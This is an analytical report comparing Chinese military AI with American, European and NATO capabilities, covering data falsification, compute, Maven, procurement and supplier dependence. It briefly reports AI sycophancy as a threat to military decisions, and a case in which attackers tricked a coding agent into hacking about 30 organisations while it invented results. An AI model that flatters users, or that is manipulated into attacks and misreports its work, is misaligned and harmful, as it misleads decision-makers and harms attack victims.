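A PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who represents the Party. Party leaders value this arrangement because it keeps the army under their control. Jones and colleagues think it could cause disagreement and confusion in combat and discourage quick action. It could also greatly reduce the benefit of AI's speed. If software cuts the analysis of a target from 25 minutes to one, but approval still takes 20, the whole process falls from 45 minutes to 21. The warship in the earlier example could travel almost 20 kilometres in those 21 minutes. Bresnick also suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralised decision-making may limit what the PLA gets from decision-support systems, and doubts whether it has enough technically skilled people.

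The Party's control of information also distorts the data that military AI relies on. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to read, and that AI systems will then learn from those reports. Suppose a brigade reports that 90 of its 100 lorries work when only 60 do. If each carries 10 tonnes, the planning software will calculate that the brigade can deliver 900 tonnes of supplies when it can deliver only 600, and a better model or a faster chip would not correct the error.

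There is good evidence of false reporting. In disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", and the CSIS study lists invented maintenance and logistics records among the likely effects of corruption. The effect on AI is Lim's inference, since he has no documented case of a PLA system that failed because of false reports.

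Lim applies the argument to only some uses of AI. A model that looks for submarines in sonar recordings avoids the problem because it learns from sensor data. The danger is greatest for software that relies on readiness reports, personnel files and supply records, which people may distort to protect their careers. This includes software for logistics, one of the few fields in which Chinese sources report regular use of AI.

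### What Chinese authors worry about

Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and examined about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control. Articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects more writing about AI, since articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period. The share of AI articles that included the statement rose only from just under 5% to about 6%.

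Articles in PLA Daily usually argue that only a person can bear responsibility for a war. Their writers also describe AI's responses as often unoriginal and limited to what its programmers foresaw, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025). They want humans to make the plans and AI to help carry them out, partly because many models are black boxes, so users can't see how an answer was reached.

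AI sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, is a "severe threat" to military decisions, according to an article that Liu describes in *China’s military warned ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The article traced the problem partly to training on human feedback. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model learns to give them. Sycophancy could be particularly harmful in an army whose staff officers are already afraid to contradict the commander, because the software would seem to confirm their advice independently.

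In June 2026 engineers at the institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter also published a warning about hallucinations, false statements that language models present as fact. MiGFlug's *China’s J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026) gives the example of a model that invents the range of a foreign fighter. A designer who relied on that number could build the wrong aircraft.

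PLA Daily also discusses bad data in some technical detail. Lim found about 340 articles that connected AI with data quality or management, and many others about falsified reports. He found none that linked the purges to false reports and those reports to military AI. His method counts keywords, so it could miss an indirect reference. It also can't show whether officers have failed to notice the problem or can't write about it in the commission's own newspaper. Either way, they can't debate remedies there.

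These worries go back several years. CSET based its 2024 study of obstacles to Chinese military AI on 59 journal articles that PLA personnel, defence engineers and academics wrote from 2020 to 2022. Blasko (2019) told a US commission that official Chinese media had criticised the PLA's command and fighting ability more often and more broadly under Xi. He took this as a sign that its leaders doubted it could beat a modern enemy. Some of the criticism is probably exaggerated, because the Party also uses it to make officers work harder.

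### Fear of American AI

Chinese military researchers seem to rate American AI highly. Chris Buckley also interviewed experts and former American officials for the New York Times review of Chinese studies mentioned in the first section. Stanciuc summarises his findings, published on 23 November 2026.

China's nuclear deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving an American first strike to hit back. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads, while the United States has around 1,800 deployed. A first strike that destroyed 90% of China's warheads would leave 62, but one that destroyed 99% would leave only six, which American missile defences might stop. A modest improvement in finding missiles could therefore greatly reduce China's ability to retaliate. AI would help most in finding mobile launchers and submarines, since satellites have already photographed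 China's silos.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a forecast and doesn't show that Washington plans to do so. China is testing AI to help its own missiles evade defences.

The studies suggest that PLA researchers regard the United States as the leader in AI and take seriously the possibility that this lead will weaken China's most important weapons. The studies are much weaker evidence of how the PLA rates its own AI, because anyone responsible for protecting a nuclear force has to plan for the worst, and a researcher who finds a grave threat is more likely to get funding. An officer could believe everything in these studies and still expect Chinese drones to do well over Taiwan.

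### Reasons to expect better

Tom Shugart argues that Americans rely too much on their recent combat experience as a guide to future success. *The Dangerous Comfort of Underselling China's Military* (Shugart and Wiley, 2026) cites the highly specific capabilities that China has bought for a war over Taiwan. The CSIS study supports part of his case, noting that American forces have spent recent decades fighting insurgents and smaller powers. It also finds the PLA most dangerous close to home, where its limited ability to supply distant operations matters less.

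AI might make up for officers' inexperience by giving them the advice a veteran would. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul suggested in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that Chinese leaders may hope for this because they distrust an officer corps that the three analysts call "weak and inexperienced". Lim relays their argument but finds almost no support for it in PLA Daily. The tenders behind their argument show that the PLA wants decision-support software, but no public trial has shown Chinese officers making better decisions with it. Inexperienced officers are also less likely to notice when the software is wrong.

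Procurement records show that the PLA buys AI from many small suppliers, whose software will not necessarily work together. As a centralised force, the PLA could in principle order every service to adopt one data format and one set of tests. The joint commands and the new training grades show that it can impose changes from above, though crews take longer to adopt them.

Exercises and patrols also produce data for training models. Scripted exercises are a poor source, and FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) similarly objects that simulations lack the chaos of real combat. Encounters with foreign forces are more useful. When the carrier *Liaoning* exercised near Japan in May 2026, Japanese fighters took off to intercept Chinese aircraft, and Chinese sensors could have recorded the fighters' radar signals and movements. No public evidence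 shows how much of this data the PLA labels and uses to train its models, and Japan can collect the same kind of data about China.

The claim that China has learnt from the war in Ukraine is the best supported, because its evidence concerns what the PLA has done, while the other arguments mostly concern what it could do. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how quickly Chinese analysts spot new drone tactics in Ukraine and how the PLA turns them into training, purchases, hardware and changes to its force structure. But watching a war doesn't show commanders how their own units would behave under fire.

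Drones are also where the PLA's institutional problems should matter least. A drone that can follow a lorry after losing its radio link doesn't depend on honest readiness reports or, once launched, on a commissar's approval. These problems should matter more in an attack on a moving aircraft carrier, which requires several services to share data, trust it and act on it within minutes.

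## What do NATO's members have on the other side?

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and American forces have used an AI targeting system in combat. The European allies spend more on defence than China but have less computing power, and they rely on American companies for chips, cloud services and most of their models. NATO itself sets common standards, supports start-ups and buys software for its own headquarters.

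### Where the chips are

Nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records give a fair idea of where chips end up. From these records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips it makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, states that the American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has 18% of the chips but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

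Other methods give China a slightly larger share. Epoch AI's database of large clusters put the Chinese share at 15% in May 2025 and the American share at about three-quarters. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's records of chip owners and gets 11% for China when it measures by electricity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as a minimum, because they include only systems that researchers could verify. The customs estimate counts chips by location, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian.

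Figures for Europe are rougher. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the European Union less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. The chart's American and Chinese shares match Epoch's from May 2025, so it may not be a new estimate, and the EU figure excludes three NATO members, Britain, Norway and Türkiye. A full 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch counted worldwide at the end of 2025 would be 1 million, compared with about 1.8 million inside China. JUPITER in Germany, one of Europe's largest public supercomputers, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and roughly 2% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

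A country's total computing power can include chips that a foreign company controls. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Some of that computing power is in Europe. For example, a Microsoft chip in Frankfurt counts toward Germany's total, but Microsoft decides who can use it.

These companies are also spending far more than their Chinese rivals. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Those plans totaled roughly $500 billion, and the companies have raised them since. China's planners expect an average of $118 billion a year of direct investment in computing networks. The gap in revenue is even wider. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms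 together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The American lead is vulnerable to a war over Taiwan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, so a war could stop most of America's new supply. But when Epoch modelled how a shock to the chip trade would spread from industry to industry, it found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States. Chips already installed would also keep working, and the United States has many more of them than China.

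The Pentagon owns very little of this computing power and rents much of what it uses. In 2022 it signed cloud agreements with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle worth up to $9 billion in total. Secret work has to run in separate, approved facilities, so the armed forces could not move it onto just any idle commercial chips.

### What American forces actually use

The best-known American system is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven's work on drone footage. The data company Palantir supplies the main software. Maven uses AI to detect objects in satellite and drone images and shows them on a map, along with other intelligence and the positions of friendly units. An officer can check a detection, mark it as a target and pass it to a unit that can strike it. The PLA has asked for most of these functions in its tenders, but American forces have had them for years.

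NATO's members have also used these systems in combat. Schuyler Moore, then the technology chief of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped to find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024. People checked each target. Moore was less impressed by software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon. In an exercise, it often did worse than human planners. In army tests described in the same reporting, soldiers recognised tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and Maven's score fell below 30% in snow. Those results are almost three years old, and image recognition has improved since.

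Maven's clearest benefit so far is saving staff time. CSET studied the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024 and found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this in exercises, and its communications and software had also improved in other ways over those 20 years, so AI explains only part of the gain. American newspapers have reported that Central Command also used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude inside it, against Iran in 2026. The published accounts don't show how often the software was right.

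In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the maximum value of its main Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. At the time, the head of the agency that runs part of the programme said Maven had more than 20,000 users.

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, giving millions of its staff access to commercial chatbots for office work. DefenseScoop reports that Google's Gemini came first and that xAI's Grok was due in early 2026, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. The first reviews were mixed. The access figure doesn't show how many people use the chatbots or how much they help, but the PLA has announced nothing on this scale.

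The United States has done less well with autonomous weapons. In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had received only hundreds by the deadline. Two prototype pilotless jets, built by General Atomics and Anduril to fly beside crewed fighters, first flew in 2025. China builds far more small drones, and the Pentagon has been trying to remove Chinese parts from its own, so this is probably American industry's weakest field.

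The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in the 2026 fiscal year, the first time the subject had its own budget line. About $9.4 billion of this was for uncrewed aircraft, including the aircraft themselves, and only about $1.2 billion was for software that connects different systems. Spending on secret programmes and on AI inside other weapons would be additional. The closest Chinese figure is from 2020. CSET estimated from that year's purchases that the PLA probably spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment, according to ChinaTechNews' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). The American figure is about eight times larger, but the two aren't directly comparable because they cover different things six years apart.

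### Europe has money and few chips

Core defence spending by the European allies and Canada rose by nearly 20% in 2025, according to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026). The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) puts that year's defence spending by the EU's 27 members, most of which are also in NATO, at €418 billion.

*Defence Spending* (2026), a survey by the Estonian think tank ICDS, estimates that the European allies and Canada will provide 42.7% of NATO's defence spending in 2026, up from 30.3% in 2021. It also projects that they could overtake the United States by the end of the decade. That projection extends past trends, using ChatGPT for the modelling, and would be wrong if Congress approved anything close to the $1.5 trillion that President Trump wants for the American armed forces.

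Nobody publishes a total for European spending on military AI. France's defence AI agency, set up in 2024, has a budget of about €300 million a year. Britain has promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that should connect its sensors and weapons by 2027. Elsewhere, the spending is spread across drone orders, software contracts and EU research grants. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, found that combined public and private spending on emerging technology was several times higher in the United States than in all of Europe.

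They also wrote that the young professionals drawn to Silicon Valley and similar places are usually not keen on military work. Investors, at least, have become keener since then. Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021 that makes the HX-2 attack drone, raised €600 million in June 2025. That month it also announced that its software had flown a Swedish Gripen fighter in practice combat over the Baltic, with a safety pilot aboard. Türkiye's Baykar is one of the world's largest exporters of armed drones. Mistral, in Paris, is Europe's leading developer of large language models and has an agreement to supply the French armed forces.

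Large joint projects have gone less smoothly. ICDS lists the cancellation of the Future Combat Air System among Europe's recent setbacks. France, Germany and Spain had planned a fighter that would fly with drones and share data with them through a "combat cloud", which made it one of the continent's most ambitious military AI projects.

### What Europe can learn from Ukraine

Ukraine isn't a NATO member, but its war gives the European allies real combat data, which neither money nor chips can quickly provide. By late 2024 a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about 2 million hours of drone video. The footage shows vehicles under camouflage, in smoke and in snow, the conditions in which Maven did badly. Kyiv has offered to let allies train models on data of this kind, while Chinese analysts mostly have to study the war from outside.

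Applying the lessons is harder than collecting them. The Wall Street Journal described a 2025 exercise in Estonia in which a team of about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in mock attacks in half a day. They used drones and Delta, Ukraine's battlefield map software, while the NATO troops made little attempt to hide as they moved around. Exercises are meant to reveal such failures, and the troops will have learned from this one, but it suggests that NATO forces, like the PLA, have improved their equipment faster than their habits.

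The war has also shown that Europe still depends partly on the United States for intelligence. In March 2025 Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended Ukraine's access to some American commercial satellite images. European governments could replace only part of what Ukraine had lost.

### June 2026: a test of dependence

Allied governments had an even more direct warning in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski write in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy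 under their contracts.

The models' skill at hacking reportedly prompted the order, and it is also why allies would want them. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and broke into a small number of them, though it also invented results that its operators had to check. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt. Defenders without an equally good model would be at a disadvantage in finding the same flaws first.

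The episode shows that Washington can cut off allies within days, but not that it singled them out, because American customers lost the same models. The known victims were businesses and government offices, and losing access for 19 days harms an office much less than losing a targeting system would harm an army at war. Allied governments should worry more that their status as allies didn't protect them. The earlier diffusion rule, from January 2025, would also have capped chip sales to 19 NATO members.

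The effects of losing foreign supply would arrive at different speeds. A supplier can close access to a model within hours. Moving from an American cloud service to another provider could take months, and a sudden cut-off would be very disruptive in the meantime. A halt to chip exports would take the longest to have an effect, because a server that a European ministry already owns keeps running for years. The safest arrangement is therefore an open-weight model on the ministry's own machines. One server with eight chips can run GLM-5.2 for about 100 users, according to the earlier calculation.

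Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something similar. They want allies to control where models run, keep open-weight models in reserve, pool computing power within a region and negotiate guarantees of access. Training a leading model independently seems out of reach for most countries. They cite estimates that the cost multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, if a leading model costs $1 billion to train today, a leading model three years from now would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion. They also warn that relying on open-weight models is politically risky, since Chinese companies now lead in them. A NATO ministry that lost its American model might have to choose between a Chinese one it distrusts and a weaker European one.

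Europe has some leverage of its own, because Nvidia's chips depend on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which use mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. But using that leverage would work slowly, as a chip embargo would, and would damage the European companies first.

Europe's position may not improve much. *Europe 2031* projects that the continent will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, compared with 15% for China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls for a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure while they still have a chance to pull ahead. That would give the allies more computing power, but they would still have to trust whoever controlled it.

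### NATO as a buyer and a standard-setter

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024, mainly to address generative AI. The strategy commits members to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. Governability means that people can notice when a system misbehaves and switch it off. Each government applies the principles to its own forces, and NATO can't punish one that doesn't.

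The alliance's most important AI purchase is a version of Maven. NATO's procurement agency completed the contract with Palantir in March 2025, six months after stating what it needed, which is very fast for NATO. The system serves Allied Command Operations, the headquarters in Belgium that would run a war in Europe. NATO hasn't disclosed the price. The purchase gives NATO commanders a tool that American forces have already used in combat, but it makes alliance planning depend on an American company.

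Two newer bodies support start-ups. DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator, offers companies grants of €100,000, followed by up to €300,000 for the most promising, and access to more than 200 test centres. The NATO Innovation Fund has €1 billion from 24 members to invest over 15 years, or about €67 million a year. The United States isn't one of the 24. Neither body buys weapons, so a successful company still has to sell its product to national governments one at a time.

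Sharing data may be NATO's hardest problem. If each pair of its 32 members needed its own connection, engineers would have to build and maintain 496 of them. With a common standard, each member needs only one, which is why NATO's work on data formats matters so much for AI. Herzog and Kunertova regard such standards as one of the alliance's strengths.

Even when allies use a common data format, the country that collected a piece of intelligence normally decides who may see it. The United States shares much more with Britain and Canada than with Hungary or Türkiye. If a Norwegian aircraft recorded an unfamiliar Russian submarine, an AI model could learn to recognise it from the recording. But Norway might not want every ally to have the recording, or even a model that could reveal what its sensors can hear. The PLA's services are also bad at sharing data, but a single government can order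 them to do it.

### Who buys more equipment?

The Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. CBS News published the estimate on 4 December 2026. The group says China's lead began in 2022, at about $3 billion.

The group's founder, Jackie Deal, says it calculated what the United States would have to pay for comparable equipment, instead of converting Chinese prices into dollars. If a Chinese shipyard built a frigate for $400 million and a similar American one would cost $1 billion, the method would count the Chinese ship as $1 billion. This is sensible for comparing what the two forces receive, but it doesn't show how much China paid, and it makes Chinese purchases look larger whenever American prices rise.

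The result also depends on which American system the analysts treat as comparable. If the Chinese frigate has poorer sensors or software, $1 billion is too high. Outsiders can count hulls from satellite images, but they can't see how well a ship's computers work, so comparisons are hardest for AI. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024) criticises earlier studies for comparing different lists of items on the two sides and for adjusting prices in categories that don't need it. The new estimate avoids ordinary currency conversion, but it still needs comparable lists for the two sides.

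A lead of $6 billion is less than 4% of the Chinese total, so a small error could erase it. Over the three years, the lead adds up to $15 billion at most, a tenth of what the Pentagon buys in one year. The comparison also covers only new purchases, and the United States still uses equipment bought over earlier decades. In 2022, before this study, Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute called exaggeration a major problem in assessments of China's military.

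The United States is still far ahead of China in total military spending, which also covers pay and upkeep. The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement* cites 2025 estimates from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, of $954 billion for the United States and $336 billion for China. President Trump recently claimed that China spends over $4 trillion on its military, about 12 times SIPRI's estimate.

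Comparing China with the whole alliance requires care because definitions of equipment spending differ. The 2024 figures below for NATO members are each country's defence spending multiplied by its equipment share, both published by NATO (2025). NATO includes research and development on major equipment, which is why its American figure is so much higher than the consultancy's.

| | Equipment spending, 2024 | What it covers |
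|---|---|---|
| China | $158 billion | Purchases, at estimated American prices |
| United States, Long Term Strategy Group | $152 billion | Purchases |
| United States, NATO's definition | $271 billion | Purchases and research |
| European allies | $141 billion | Purchases and research |
| Canada | $6 billion | Purchases and research |

By NATO's own definition, the alliance spent $418 billion on equipment, but that figure includes research and China's $158 billion does not. Without research, the Pentagon's purchases came to $152 billion. If none of the European and Canadian money went to research, the alliance as a whole bought $299 billion of equipment, 1.9 times as much as China. If research took as large a share of that money as it seems to in the United States, the total was about $235 billion, or 1.5 times as much. China may therefore have overtaken the Pentagon in purchases, but not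 NATO, and the European allies have increased their budgets a good deal since 2024.

The allies also get less from each dollar. They buy several competing types of tank, fighter and frigate, each with its own spare parts and software, while China can order one design in large numbers. None of these totals measures how much of the equipment contains AI.

### China beside each of them

The cells below use the most recent figures that allow some comparison. The spending row is the weakest.

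| | China | United States | European allies | NATO as an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | About 10% of world supply since 2022. Epoch AI, October 2026. Excludes chips rented abroad | 72% of world supply since 2022. Epoch AI, October 2026. Includes chips rented to foreigners | Under 5% for the EU. MUFG, early 2026. Probably rests on 2025 data | No published figure. Relies on members and contractors |
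| Leading models | MiniMax-M4, score 47. Artificial Analysis, December 2026. Public tests may flatter it | Claude Fable 5.2, score 65. Artificial Analysis, December 2026. Excludes unreleased models | Mistral, behind the Chinese leaders. Artificial Analysis, late 2025. Present gap uncertain | None of its own |
| Military AI spending | Over $1.6 billion a year. CSET, from 2020 purchases. Old, and secret work is hard to count | $13.4 billion requested for autonomy. Pentagon, fiscal 2026. Includes whole drones, excludes secret work | No total. France alone about €300 million a year. French government, 2024. Definitions vary | No total. Price of its Maven system undisclosed, 2025 |
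| Fielded systems | Many drones, and some AI in logistics. RAND's review of Chinese reports, 2026. Unconfirmed abroad | Maven, over 20,000 users. US officials, May 2025. Combat accuracy unpublished | National drones and targeting software. Company and government statements, 2025. Extent of use unclear | Maven at its operational headquarters. NATO, 2025. Performance unpublished |

### A war over Taiwan

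The columns can't simply be added together for a war in the Pacific, because NATO's mutual-defence clause doesn't cover that region. A Chinese missile strike on Hawaii, or on an American base in Guam or Japan, would not trigger the clause, though an attack on California would.

European governments could still choose to help, but they disagree about how far to go. Herzog and Kunertova recall that after visiting China in 2023, French President Macron warned Europe against getting "caught up in crises that are not ours", by which he meant Taiwan. Britain and most of the eastern allies take a harder line on China, though many of them would have to keep their forces at home in case Russia took advantage of America's absence.

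European allies could send software and data to the Pacific more easily than brigades. Allies could share satellite images and warnings of cyberattacks, or stop servicing Chinese chipmaking machines, without deploying anyone. The United States would look first to Japan and Australia, which are not in NATO, for ships, bases and aircraft close to Taiwan.
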